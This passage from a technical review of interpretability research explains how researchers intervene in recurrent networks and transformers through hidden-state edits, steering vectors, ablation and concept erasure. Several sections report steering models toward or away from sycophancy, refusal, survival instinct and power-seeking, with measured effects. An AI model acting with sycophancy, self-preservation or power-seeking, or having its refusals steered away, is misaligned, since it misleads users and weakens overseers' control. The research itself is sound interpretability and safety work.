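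Without the right unit, the LSTM did little better than chance (50%) on most sentences with a misleading noun. On short sentences such as "the boy greets the guy", removing any single unit lowered accuracy by less than 10 points. Only the template sentences showed both effects. On a mixed set of sentences from Wikipedia, removing the plural unit reduced accuracy from 93.9% to 75.3%, but removing the singular unit had no comparable effect. Lakretz and colleagues replicated their key findings in networks with other random starting weights and settings.

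The LSTM still handled the short sentences because it also stores number in other units. Lakretz and colleagues identified ten short-range units that hold the number of the most recent noun. After "the boy near the cars", they encode a plural. Removing all ten together lowered accuracy on the easier sentences significantly more than removing ten random units. Removing only unit 988 and testing only short sentences would therefore have missed that unit's role in tracking number.

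The gates keep the second noun from overwriting the two long-range units. At a singular subject, unit 988 clears its old content and stores a new value. Its forget gate then stays close to 1 and its input gate close to 0 until the verb, so "cars" hardly affects it. Unit 776 does the same for plural subjects. A third unit, 1150, helps control these gates. Its activity is positive between the subject and the main verb, which pushes the forget gates of both number units towards 1 and their input gates towards 0. At the verb its activity drops below zero, which has the opposite effect and lets new content in.

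The two papers suggest different causes for the LSTM's mistakes. Giulianelli and colleagues found that the signal was already weak at the subject. Lakretz and colleagues found that the long-range units were almost always right even when the LSTM chose the wrong verb, and suspected interference from the short-range units. Both observations could be correct. A classifier that uses the whole hidden state may depend heavily on short-range units, in which case a correction along its direction would partly change units that the next noun overwrites. One could test this by comparing a correction applied only to units 776 and 988 with one that leaves them out.

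### Overwriting the whole memory

Wu and colleagues replaced the entire hidden state of their 12-unit network, which has no gates. They trained it to predict the next letter in sequences where the word ABCD appears between runs of 1 to 20 Es. The experiment begins at a step where the network has the state for E in memory, reads A and predicts B. They replaced the state in memory with the typical state for A, B or C, and supplied the letter that normally comes next:

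| State in memory | Letter read | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| E (no change) | A | B |
| A | B | C |
| B | C | D |
| C | D | E |

These replacements moved the network one, two or three letters further into the word, and the prediction changed accordingly each time. Wu and colleagues take this as evidence that the hidden states cause the predictions. But they changed the letter along with the state, and in the training sequences the letter alone is enough to predict the next one. C always follows B, D always follows C, and E always follows D, so a network could produce every row of the table without using its memory.

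The equations show how to separate the two influences. The network's update and its output layer are both weighted sums, so we can combine them into

logits(t) = U·x(t) + V·h(t−1) + c

where x(t) is the current letter, h(t−1) is the state in memory, and U, V and c are fixed after training. Replacing h(t−1) with another state p changes the logits by V·(p − h(t−1)), whatever letter the network reads. An experimenter could measure this directly by keeping the letter the same and changing only the state.

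Within these sequences, memory helps predict the next letter only after an E. If the network has read k Es in a row, the probability that the next letter is A is 1/(21 − k), which is 5% after one E and 100% after twenty. This is consistent with the network having many different states for E.

They also trained networks on the words CDAB, AB and ABCD, again among Es. Here "CD" leads to A if it begins a word and to E if it ends one, so the current letter alone no longer determines the prediction. In a comparison of ten runs, the trained networks had more distinct hidden states than untrained ones. Swapping the two hidden states for D while keeping the letter the same would better test whether the state controls the prediction. Researchers have also edited networks that reverse lists, which are a harder case because their output depends on the order of the whole input.

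### Reusing part of a word

In their second experiment, Wu and colleagues tested whether overwriting the memory can help a network combine parts of words it has already learned. They trained two identical networks on the words ABCD, GHI and JKLMN, surrounded by Es, and then trained both further on a new word, ABCDLMN. Both halves of the new word appeared in the original training, but the step from D to L did not, because E always followed D and L always followed K.

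They left one network alone. In the other, they intervened every time the sequence reached D:

1. The network has read A, B and C, so its memory holds the state for C. Reading D from this state would make it predict E.
2. They replace this state with the average state that the network has after J.
3. They pair the new state with the letter K. The network has seen this combination many times in JKLMN, so it predicts L.
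4. The sequence then does continue with L, and the network is in a position to continue with M and N as it would in JKLMN.

The unmodified network's predictions got worse when the new word appeared, as often happens when recurrent networks have to recombine familiar parts. The modified network predicted the new sequence more accurately during the further training. However, the experimenters chose a replacement that makes the network predict L exactly where L is correct, so some of the higher accuracy comes directly from the intervention and may not reflect faster learning. Turning the intervention off after training and testing both networks again would show how much the modified network had learned.

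Wu and colleagues also tried changing only the input, so that the network read K at the critical point while its hidden state was still the one for C. This didn't help, whereas changing only the state did. The logit equation may explain why. In training, K always came with the state for J, so nothing determined how much of the evidence for L should come from the letter and how much from the state. If the network relied mostly on the state, reading K with the wrong state would not reliably produce L. This control is the better evidence that the hidden state matters, because K alone would in principle have been enough to predict L.

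### Steering Mamba and RWKV

Modern recurrent models have many layers and a residual stream, like transformers. Instead of attention, each layer uses its own recurrent state to pass information from one token to the next. Experimenters can therefore intervene on either the residual stream or the recurrent state, and overwriting one layer's state no longer replaces the model's whole memory.

In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) tried steering two recurrent models, Mamba with 2.8 billion parameters and RWKV-v5 with 7 billion, by changing the activations passed between layers and by changing the recurrent state. They expected recurrent models to be easier to steer than transformers because the recurrent state compresses the earlier text into a small space.

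For their test, Paulo and colleagues used multiple-choice questions about seven behaviours, including hallucination, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), refusal and survival instinct. One question asks whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang. Each question has two answers, one of which shows the behaviour. They averaged the activations at the answer letter for each kind of answer, and took the difference between the two averages. They added the resulting vector to the residual stream with strengths usually between −3 and 3, and measured the change in the probability of the answer that shows the behaviour.

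The largest change in probability in Mamba was 0.15, for survival instinct. In BTLM, a transformer with 3 billion parameters pretrained on the same data, the largest change was 0.2, for hallucination. Mamba responded somewhat less than BTLM for many of the behaviours, and sycophancy and refusal hardly changed in either model.

On some behaviours, again including sycophancy and refusal, steering also affected RWKV-v5 less than Llama 2 7B, a transformer of similar size. But RWKV-v5's responses were steadier, whereas in Llama 2 stronger steering didn't always produce a bigger change in the same direction.

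These results don't support the idea that recurrent models are easier to steer, but they don't firmly establish that they are harder to steer. The four models' activations differ in size, and Paulo and colleagues did not rescale their vectors to a common length, so a strength of 3 does not produce the same size of change in each model. They also report the layer with the largest effect at each strength. Random variation between layers would therefore produce some apparent effect on its own, which makes small changes harder to interpret.

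### Adding to the recurrent state

For the second method, Paulo and colleagues computed the same difference of means from the recurrent state. Adding this vector to the state also changed the behaviour of both models. Combining it with the residual-stream vector gave slightly larger effects overall, but always smaller than the sum of their separate effects. For survival instinct in Mamba, where the responses were irregular, the combination did slightly worse.

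The flattening of probabilities near 0% and 100% can explain only a little of this. If each vector alone raised a probability from 50% to 65%, and their effects on the logits added up exactly, both together would raise it to about 78%, close to the 80% that simple addition would give. Paulo and colleagues suggest a different reason: the recurrent state depends on the residual stream, so a vector added to the stream has already changed the state by the time the second vector is added. For this overlap to explain the result, moving the state further in the same direction must also have a diminishing effect, because in a network of weighted sums, making the same change twice would double its effect.

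The researchers also added a vector to the recurrent state, but only once, at the last token before the reply, whereas their residual-stream method added its vector at every token. For RWKV-v5, they subtracted the state after the prompt "Write in English" from the state after "Use French", and added half the difference before the model answered "Tell me a story about dogs." The model wrote the story in French. A vector made from prompts about hate and love produced a story about sullen, unwelcoming dogs with scorched fur. These stories are individual examples, with no count of how often the method worked.

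### Amplifying what is already there

Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, tried to improve the general performance of Mamba and related state-space models, which are recurrent networks whose state changes by rules borrowed from control theory. In a Mamba model with 130 million parameters, they identified layer 20 as a bottleneck that too much information has to pass through, and selected the 668 of its 768 components whose activations varied most with the input.

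They then set each component to zero in turn and measured how much worse the model predicted the next token. Removing any one of 435 components reduced accuracy by at least 2%, and they multiplied these by 5 when running the model. Removing any one of another 155 made little difference, and they multiplied those by 2. This strengthens patterns that are already present and inserts no new concept. The method amplifies 590 of the 768 components, or 77%, so the bottleneck is a broad target.

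Mohan and colleagues report an average improvement of 8.27% across seven models and six benchmarks. But for Mamba itself, they report an average improvement of 23.32% and a largest improvement of 17.5%, on the instruction-following benchmark IFEval. These two figures can't both be true on the same scale. In a separate comparison, amplifying the chosen components left Mamba's accuracy on IFEval at 72.5%, the same as the baseline.

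That comparison is more informative about where a change does harm. The same kind of amplification in neighbouring layers reduced accuracy to between 59% and 69%. Within layer 20, accuracy was 67% after amplifying random components and 33.5% after amplifying those with the highest variance. So the model tolerated a large change to the selected components but not to others, although the size of any benefit is doubtful.

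### Why a change lasts or fades

The simplest case is a change of size d to one LSTM memory cell. If the gates stay as they would have been, then after n further steps the remaining change is

d × f(1) × f(2) × … × f(n)

because the forget gate multiplies the old content at each step. Small differences between gates add up quickly:

| Forget gate at every step | Left after 10 steps | Left after 100 steps |
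|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 99% | 90% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 37% |
| 0.9 | 35% | 0.003% |
| 0.5 | 0.1% | practically nothing |

How many steps a change must last also depends on how much text each step covers. The LSTM that handles agreement reads whole words, so a change has to last only a few steps to reach the verb. Radford and colleagues' network reads bytes, so 100 steps may cover less than two sentences. OpenAI suspected that this network retained information poorly over hundreds or thousands of steps. A single change to its sentiment unit would probably not last through a long review unless the new text kept renewing it.

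In the agreement network, how long a change lasts depends on the unit. A change to a short-range unit should last until the next noun. A change to a long-range unit should last through several nouns and then disappear around the main verb, when unit 1150 lets the gates replace the old content. So changing the stored number of "boys" could affect "greet" without affecting the verb of the next sentence.

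A change can also grow, because the gates depend on the hidden state. After making a single correction at the subject, Giulianelli and colleagues found that classifiers also identified the subject's grammatical number more accurately at later words, and in some cases the improvement grew as the sentence went on. The gates changed too, although the intervention did not change them directly. The formula above then no longer holds exactly, since the altered gates may preserve the change better or let in new information that agrees with it.

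Wu and colleagues' network has no gates, so the letters it reads don't affect how a change to its hidden state shrinks or grows. If M is the part of its weight matrix that multiplies the previous state, a change d becomes M·d after one step, M·M·d after two, and so on, at a rate fixed by training. The network therefore cannot hold information until a particular letter arrives and then drop it, which the LSTM's number units do at the verb.

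Mamba has such control over its memory, through a quantity called Δ that it computes from the input. In simplified form, one entry of its state changes as

s(t) = exp(−a·Δ(t))·s(t−1) + Δ(t)·b(t)·x(t)

where a is positive, x(t) is the new input and b(t) scales it. With a = 1 and Δ = 0.01, the state keeps 99% of its old value and takes in little that is new. With Δ = 2 it keeps only 14%, and the new input has a much larger effect. An inserted pattern therefore lasts as long as the following tokens produce small values of Δ in the entries that hold it, and a few tokens with large values can erase it.

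When a model generates its own text, the effect of a change to its hidden state can also persist through the words it has already produced. Once RWKV-v5 has begun its story with "Il était une fois", those words become part of its input, and any competent language model would probably continue in French. The story could therefore stay French long after the vector added to the state had faded. This cannot happen in the agreement experiments, because the network receives the same sentence with and without the intervention. An experimenter could measure how long a vector lasts in Mamba or RWKV in the same way, by feeding one fixed text to the changed and unchanged models and comparing their predictions at each token.

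## How does an added pattern change what a transformer writes?

A vector added to a transformer's residual stream can stay in the stream and directly change the output scores for the next word. It can also change what later layers compute at the same token and, through attention, what the model computes at later tokens.

### From the edited layer to the output scores

Because each layer adds its output to the residual stream, we can split the effect of an edit into separate contributions, a decomposition that *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes as central to the field. If we add a·v at some layer, the final hidden state changes by

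Δh = a·v + Σ (Δattentionₖ + Δfeedforwardₖ), summed over the later layers

If we ignore the final normalisation, the logit of a token with output weights u then changes by u·Δh. The direct effect is a(u·v). The rest is indirect and depends on how the later layers' outputs change.

The earlier toy model, which chooses between "cheese" and "bread", has no later layers, so the whole effect is direct. Adding v = (0.6, 0.8) at strength 3 raises the "cheese" logit by 4.2 and lowers the "bread" logit by 0.6, whatever the hidden state was before.

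An edit at the last layer of a real model works the same way. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) trained such vectors to improve mathematical reasoning. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a single last-layer vector closed over half of the performance gap between the original model and a fully trained one, mainly by making "To" a more likely first word of the answer. The corresponding vector in a Llama model made "Step" more likely. When the program always picked the most likely token, starting the answer with the chosen word worked even better than adding the vector, probably because the vector also affected every later token, where the word was no longer useful. So a large improvement on a reasoning test can come from one well-chosen first word, which the model then continues sensibly.

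Edits at earlier layers also have indirect effects, which need not grow in proportion to the edit's strength. Suppose we give the toy model one later feed-forward neuron with activation max(0, h₂ − 2), where h₂ is the second entry of the hidden state. The neuron adds twice its activation to that entry. At strength 1, h₂ rises from 1 to 1.8, so the neuron stays off and the effect is purely direct. At strength 2, h₂ reaches 2.6 and the neuron adds another 1.2. "Cheese" then leads "bread" by 4.6, compared with 2.2 without the neuron, so the neuron contributes more than half of the lead.

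Because of these indirect effects, comparing an early layer's vector with the output weights may reveal little about what the vector does. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) made this comparison for vectors trained in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The layer 2 vector pointed towards programming terms, the layer 17 vector towards words about checking and validating, and the layer 30 vector towards connectives such as "because" and "therefore". The paper suggests that the model verifies its steps in the middle layers. The programming terms, however, have no obvious connection to maths problems, and 30 more layers process the layer 2 vector before the output. The tokens that a vector points towards are better evidence of what it does at layer 30 than at layer 2 or 17.

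### Through attention to later tokens

Each attention layer has several heads that work in parallel. From every token's hidden state, a head computes three vectors: a query q, a key k and a value z. To update token i, it compares that token's query with the keys of all tokens j up to and including i:

score(i, j) = q(i)·k(j) / √d

weight(i, j) = softmax of the scores over j

output(i) = Σⱼ weight(i, j) · O·z(j)

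Here d is the length of the query and O is a fixed matrix. According to Zhang and colleagues, queries and keys determine which tokens the head takes information from, while the values and O determine what information it moves. The program stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in a key-value cache so it doesn't need to recompute them for each new token. Adding a vector at one token changes the keys and values that the higher layers store for that token, and later tokens use these altered entries.

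Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, measured which of these parts matters for steering. They added vectors that control whether a model refuses a request, in three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They then blocked one part of the vector's effect at a time and recorded how much steering success they lost, averaged over the models and two sets of prompts:

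| What they blocked | Loss of steering success |
|---|---|
| All changes to the attention weights | 8.83% |
| All changes to the values | 64.00% |
| Only the vector's direct contribution to the values | 47.00% |
| Only the vector's direct contribution to the feed-forward blocks | 45.17% |

Blocking one part also changes what reaches the others, so the losses overlap and don't add up to 100%. The loss for attention weights was low, so the vector still worked when every head kept the attention weights it would have had without the vector. The vector worked mostly by changing the information the heads moved.

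An attention head computes values as a weighted sum, so a given vector always contributes the same direction to the head's output, and only the size of the contribution varies with the input. Cheng and colleagues compared these contributions with the output vocabulary. One vector for Gemma 2 2B matched only junk tokens such as "httphttps" when they compared it directly, but its contribution through one head matched "prohibition" and "forbidding".

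Cheng and colleagues also compared vectors from three methods, a difference of means and two kinds of training. The vectors had cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42, yet they acted through mostly the same connections between components, with an overlap of about 90% or more. About a tenth of the connections were enough to recover 85% of the effect. This helps explain how different vectors can produce the same output, since they share a part that affects the later layers, and much of the rest has little effect. The researchers could set 85% to 96% of a vector's entries to zero and keep most of its effect. But they tested only one concept and one layer per model, and other concepts may depend more on which tokens the attention heads attend to.

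### One prompt token or every generated token

Suppose an experimenter changes a single token in the middle of the prompt. The added vector has no direct route to the next word, because the model computes that word from the hidden state at the last token. It can act only through attention. If we ignore normalisation, a head's output shifts by

(share of attention on changed tokens) × a·O·Z·v

where Z is the matrix that computes values. If a head spreads its attention evenly over 20 tokens, a change to one of them arrives at 5% of full size. After 200 tokens it arrives at 0.5%. Real heads concentrate on a few tokens, so the effect may last much longer if they find the changed token relevant. As in the recurrent models, the words the model has already written can also keep the topic going.

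When the experimenter adds the pattern at every token, it changes each new token directly as well as through the earlier tokens, so the same strength can have a far larger effect.

Changing one token also affects where the heads look differently from changing all of them. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, work through the case in which the same vector enters a head at every token. If it adds r to each query and s to each key, the product in the score becomes

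(q(i) + r)·(k(j) + s) = q(i)·k(j) + q(i)·s + r·k(j) + r·s

The terms q(i)·s and r·s are the same for every j, so softmax cancels them, and only r·k(j) can move attention between tokens. If the experimenter changes only one earlier token, q(i)·s is added to that token's score alone and no longer cancels. For example, three tokens with equal scores each get a third of the attention. Raising one score by 1.1 gives that token 60%, but raising all three by the same amount changes nothing.

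In *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025) argue that changing the activations at every generated token is needlessly unstable, because each change affects higher layers and later tokens, where it combines with further changes. They instead edit the key-value cache once, after the model has processed the prompt. At every layer, they add one vector to the stored key and another to the stored value of the prompt's final token. The model doesn't recompute these entries, so the edits can't build up from layer to layer.

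Tests of vectors for step-by-step reasoning covered six models and four benchmarks. When the program always chose the most likely token, editing the cache beat ordinary steering in 19 of the 24 comparisons. For Llama-3.2-3B on science questions, accuracy was 79.3% with the cache edit, 74.2% with ordinary steering and 74.3% with neither. But the cache edit beat a prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning in only 13 of the 24 comparisons, about what chance would give.

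*Knowledge Packs* (2026) also edits the cache once but changes only the values. Many models rotate each key by an angle that depends on the token's position, so a difference between keys taken from one position can point in the wrong direction at another. Belitsky and colleagues' method changes both keys and values and still works, but their main comparison doesn't separate the effects of the two changes.

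### Activation addition

Turner and colleagues introduced activation addition in 2023. It needs only a single pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate":

1. Pad the shorter prompt so that both have the same number of tokens.
2. Run the model on each and record the hidden states entering one layer.
3. Subtract the second set from the first, position by position, and multiply the result by the strength.
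4. Run the model on the user's prompt, add the result to the first few tokens at the same layer, and let the model continue.

The method changes only the beginning of the prompt, so it influences the generated words mainly through attention. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, an expanded version of the original paper, gives some examples. Without steering, the model continued "I hate you because" with "you are the most disgusting thing I have ever seen". With the love vector, it wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". With a vector about weddings, it continued "I went up to my friend and said" with remarks about an episode of a programme called *Wedding Season*. The vector changed the subject to weddings, but the remarks are an odd thing to say to a friend.

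The paper also measured the effect in GPT-2-XL, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion parameters. The researchers subtracted the activations for a space from those for "weddings". Adding the resulting vector at layer 16 with strength 1 made the model better at predicting sentences about weddings. In a separate test of different layers, the method worked even at the first layer and worked best at layer 6, where over 90% of the generated texts were about weddings, compared with about 2% without steering. For a range of other topics, at strength 2, the share of relevant texts rose by only 5% to 25%.

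This method is now of historical interest. The expanded paper tested the love vector at layer 6 and strength 3 on a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. With the vector, the model continued negative film reviews positively 34.9% of the time, compared with 20.0% without steering and 24.6% with an instruction in the prompt. The best competing method reached 45.9%. The vector reduced toxicity by 20% on one set of prompts but by only 6% on another, where the best method reduced it by 37%. The vector also made the text noticeably less fluent.

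### Contrastive activation addition

The two prompts in a pair differ in many ways besides the intended one, so in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023), Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues averaged over many pairs. They used multiple-choice questions about behaviours such as sycophancy and took the difference between the mean activations at the answer letter. Paulo and colleagues later applied this method to Mamba.

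In the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, the vector worked best around layer 13 of 32. The researchers added it at every token after the user's prompt, typically at strengths such as 1 and −1, so it directly affected each generated word. In the multiple-choice tests, the model outputs only a letter, and they measured how the vector changed that letter's probability. They also had GPT-4 rate longer answers for how strongly they showed the behaviour. This is a better test of steering, because a vector taken from answer letters might affect only the choice of letter.

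Later researchers have mostly used the method as a baseline, but it still works on newer models. When Luo and colleagues applied it to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, at a strength chosen to maximise the intended effects, the model's score for truthful and informative answers rose from 46.1 to 76.8. At the same strength, its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, fell from 75.2% to 14.0%.

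### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

The best-known demonstration used a sparse autoencoder instead of pairs of prompts. In 2024 Templeton and colleagues found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that was active on text about the Golden Gate Bridge and on pictures of it. The autoencoder worked on the residual stream about halfway through the model. If f is the feature's current activation and d its direction, they changed the hidden state at every token by

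h becomes h + (c − f)d

and set c to ten times the highest activation they had seen in ordinary text. Suppose that highest value was 5. At a token unrelated to the bridge, where f = 0, the edit adds 50d. At a token where the feature is already at 5, it adds 45d. The edit is a clamp, and no ordinary text would produce an activation so large.

When someone asked the changed model about its physical form, it answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge, though it normally says that it is an AI without a body. The answer shows that a feature found without labels can do more than make a word more frequent, since it changed how the model described itself. But this is one conversation at an extreme setting, and it doesn't show how often a typical feature would work so well. It also isn't evidence that sparse autoencoders are the best source of vectors, and simple baselines later outperformed them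 at steering in the benchmark *AxBench* (2025).

### Grafting "cheese" into LLaMA-3

Wu and colleagues overwrote neurons instead of adding a vector. They gave LLaMA-3-8B a prompt, grafted the pattern for "cheese", "cake" or "cheesecake" into the hidden state at one of the prompt's tokens, and let the model generate text without further changes. Grafting sets the neurons to the values they normally have for the word, so it doesn't require choosing a strength.

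Each graft biased the text towards its topic. In the reverse experiment, Wu and colleagues set the same neurons to zero, and the model could then avoid the word even with prompts designed to elicit it. The main text supports both claims with example outputs, but neither the main text nor the appendix gives a success rate, so the experiment shows that grafting can work but not how often. Wu and colleagues also don't specify the layer or the token position.

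The position matters because the pattern represents having just read "cheese". Adding it at the last token of the prompt should make the model continue as though the prompt had ended with that word, and "cake" might be a more natural next word than "cheese". Adding it at an earlier token should act more like a mention of cheese that later tokens can attend to. Success there would be more impressive, because the effect would have to reach the last token through attention.

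Wu and colleagues took all three patterns from a single passage that praises cheesecake and repeats the three words throughout, which suggests another explanation for the results. Neurons that were steady across the passage may represent desserts, or enthusiastic writing about food, instead of the individual word. The researchers' detectors did distinguish the three words, but the test passage was very similar to the original. A useful control would be to graft the average values for another word from the passage, such as "dessert". If "cheese" produced text about cheese and "dessert" didn't, the pattern would contain more than the passage's general topic.

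### When steering disturbs attention

Luo and colleagues studied what happens when an experimenter adds a vector r to the queries instead of the residual stream. At strength a, this changes the score for token j by

a·r·k(j) / √d

It can therefore act only by changing how a head distributes its attention. The researchers found that a head normally concentrates on a few tokens. In texts of about 250 tokens, fewer than 30 received 80% of the attention. They call these the focus tokens and the rest the tail. Steering often moved attention from the focus tokens to the tail, more so at higher strengths. In one maths problem, a model steered towards power-seeking wrote that the price of a pizza was missing, although the prompt stated it.

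An obvious remedy is to remove every part of r that changes attention. But this also removes the steering. Taking out the directions that accounted for just 20% of the variation among keys eliminated most of the effect on truthfulness. Luo and colleagues therefore remove only the directions that separate focus tokens from tail tokens, a method they call steering via key-orthogonal projections, or SKOP:

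1. Run the unsteered model on 4,000 ordinary tasks and identify each head's focus tokens.
2. Subtract the keys of tail tokens from the keys of focus tokens, and find the few directions that account for 90% of these differences, measured by squared length.
3. Project those directions out of r.
4. Use the projected vector in the 20% of heads where steering would disturb the focus most, and the original vector in the others.

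Suppose a head has the query (1, 0), and the prompt contains two focus tokens, "pizza" and "$12", plus two filler words (the tail). For simplicity, we omit the division by √d and use a strength of 1. The steering vector is r = (−1, 1). The keys of the focus and tail tokens differ mainly in their first entry, so SKOP sets that entry of r to zero, which gives (0, 1).

| Token | Key | Attention before | With r | With projected r |
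|---|---|---|---|---|
| "$12" | (2, 1) | 44% | 44% | 78% |
| "pizza" | (2, −1) | 44% | 6% | 10% |
| First filler word | (0, 1) | 6% | 44% | 10% |
| Second filler word | (0, −1) | 6% | 6% | 1% |

The original vector cuts the total attention on the focus tokens from 88% to 50%. The projected vector leaves the total at 88% but still shifts attention from "pizza" to "$12". Luo and colleagues suspect that such shifts among the focus tokens produce most of the remaining steering effect, although they haven't tested this directly.

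Their main results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct include these scores, where another language model rated power-seeking from 1 to 4:

| Method | Power-seeking | Truthful and informative answers | Science questions | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.83 | 46.1 | 66.3% | 75.2% |
| Ordinary query steering | 2.55 | 66.1 | 34.2% | 22.5% |
| SKOP | 2.51 | 65.9 | 65.0% | 66.6% |

SKOP kept 94% of the increase in power-seeking and 99% of the increase in truthfulness, while avoiding most of the damage. A competing method that changes the input to the attention heads had stronger effects, reaching 2.91 for power-seeking and 81.6 for truthfulness, but it lowered accuracy even more. In a separate test, a vector made the model put its answers in quotation marks while it searched long texts for a planted fact. With 16,000 tokens of text, the model found the fact 97.8% of the time without steering,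 88.2% under SKOP and 72.6% under ordinary query steering.

These results seem to conflict with Cheng and colleagues' finding that attention weights hardly matter. But a vector added to the queries can act only by changing the attention weights, while a vector added to the residual stream can also act through the values and the feed-forward blocks. The two teams also measured different things. The changes that steering makes to attention weights may be unnecessary for steering but still harm the model's other abilities.

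All four demonstrations above changed hidden states, not queries, and Luo and colleagues leave hidden-state changes to future work. One could test them by adding a vector to the residual stream, freezing the attention weights as Cheng and colleagues did, and giving the model maths problems. If its accuracy recovered, shifts in attention would be the main cause of the damage here too. If it didn't, the harm would be coming through the values or the feed-forward blocks, and projecting away from the keys would not be enough to prevent it.

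## How is a pattern removed, and does the concept disappear?

A neuron always has some value, so an experimenter who removes a pattern has to put another value in its place. Interpretability researchers call this ablation. The choice of replacement affects how much of the concept disappears and how much else changes.

### Choosing a replacement value

Suppose a neuron has the value 6 in texts about cheese, which make up 10% of all texts, and 4 in the rest, so its average is 4.2. A second neuron, in the next layer, computes max(0, 3 − h), where h is the first neuron's value, so it outputs 0 for all of these texts.

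| Removal | First neuron, cheese texts | First neuron, other texts | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Set to zero | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Set to the average | 4.2 | 4.2 | 0 |
| Set to the most common value | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Copy from a random text | 4 or 6 | 4 or 6 | 0 |
| Subtract 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 for cheese texts, 1 for others |

Zeroing makes the two kinds of text look the same, but it also switches on a neuron that no ordinary text activates, and that neuron could cause the change in output. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a model. Projecting out a direction can cause the same problem, because it sets the value along that direction to zero. Subtracting 2 gives cheese texts a normal value but pushes the value for other texts below the neuron's usual range.

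Using the average is often safer, but its effect depends on which texts the experimenter averages over. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that using the average, or values from another input, deletes only the information that varies across the chosen texts. If all of those texts were about cheese, the average would be 6 and using it would remove nothing.

An average can also be a value the neuron never takes, as when a neuron that is always either −3 or 5 averages 1. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024) tried each neuron's most common value instead. Copying from another input always supplies a value the model really produced, but the result depends on which input is used, so experimenters have to repeat the test with many inputs. Optimal ablation, described in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024), uses the constant that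 harms the model's predictions least, so no constant could have avoided the damage that remains.

In some models, the choice between zeros and averages makes little difference. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the five attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for the GSM8K maths problems. Performance fell by about 41% with zeros and 36% with averages, a difference within the variation between samples. Removing five random heads lowered performance by about 6%.

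*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared the losses from setting units to zero with the losses from setting them to an average value. The two had a correlation of at least 0.988 in most models but only 0.54 in GPT-2. Where the correlation was high, the average was within about 0.0001 of zero, so the two methods made almost the same change. In GPT-2, the average was often clearly different from zero. However, the test used a single average for all units, which could still have been an unusual value for a particular unit.

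### Concept erasure

Removing one direction may leave other traces of a concept. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) removes them in rounds. The experimenter trains a linear classifier to detect the concept, projects out the directions it uses, trains a new classifier on what is left, and repeats until a new classifier does no better than guessing.

*LEACE* (2023), short for least-squares concept erasure, replaces the rounds with one formula. It relies on a theorem that a linear classifier can do no better than a constant guess if and only if the average hidden state is the same for every class. The proof that equal averages are sufficient starts from the fact that a linear classifier's average score for a class depends only on that class's average hidden state. With the usual (convex) measures of error, replacing every hidden state with its class average therefore can't increase the classifier's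 error. If the averages are all equal, this replacement makes the classes identical, so the classifier can only make a constant guess.

Many edits make the averages equal, and LEACE picks the one that changes the hidden states least, measured by the mean squared change. For a concept that is either present or absent, we can write it as

h becomes h − [w·(h − m) / (w·δ)] δ

where m is the overall average and δ is the difference of means. The vector w is Σ⁻¹δ, where Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the neurons vary together. So LEACE removes the concept along δ, but uses a classifier's direction to decide how much to remove.

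The earlier example with neurons A and B shows why this helps. Cheese raises only A, while sentence length raises both. Here δ = (3, 0) and w is proportional to (1, −1). With equal numbers of four kinds of text, the methods give:

| Text | Before | Project out δ | One round of INLP | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese, short sentence | (4, 1) | (0, 1) | (2.5, 2.5) | (2.5, 1) |
| Cheese, long sentence | (8, 5) | (0, 5) | (6.5, 6.5) | (6.5, 5) |
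| Other, short sentence | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (2.5, 1) |
| Other, long sentence | (5, 5) | (0, 5) | (5, 5) | (6.5, 5) |

Projecting out δ removes the concept but also all of A's information about sentence length. If INLP's classifier uses the weights (1, −1), one round leaves higher values for cheese texts. A second round would remove the only remaining direction and set both neurons to 0 for every text. LEACE removes the concept and keeps the information about length in both neurons. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that projecting out the difference of means is the same as LEACE when all the neurons average zero, have the same variance and are uncorrelated, which isn't true of A and B.

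The LEACE paper compared LEACE with INLP on BERT, an older language model whose hidden states have 768 entries. To remove information about 18 parts of speech, such as noun and verb, LEACE took out 17 dimensions. INLP took out 360 in 20 rounds, and a classifier could still do better than always guessing the most common part of speech. Removing the information with INLP did the most harm to BERT's word predictions at layer 6, while removing it with LEACE did the most harm at layer 11. Because INLP had deleted nearly half of the hidden state, its result is weak evidence about where part-of-speech information matters.

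### What the guarantee leaves out

LEACE's guarantee doesn't cover non-linear classifiers. Suppose a neuron's value h is 2 or −2, equally often, for texts about cheese, and 0 for all others. The average is 0 for both groups, so LEACE would not change the neuron, yet its absolute value identifies the concept perfectly. The model itself could compute this absolute value with two feed-forward neurons, max(0, h) and max(0, −h), which add up to 2 for cheese texts and 0 for others. A linear classifier could then find the concept again one layer later.

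Even for linear classifiers, the guarantee is limited. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that a linear score can still help to rank texts after the averages have become equal. For example, if a neuron's activation is 3 in a quarter of cheese texts, −1 in the rest and always 0 in other texts, both averages are 0. But classifying every text below −0.5 as cheese would identify three-quarters of the cheese texts with no false alarms.

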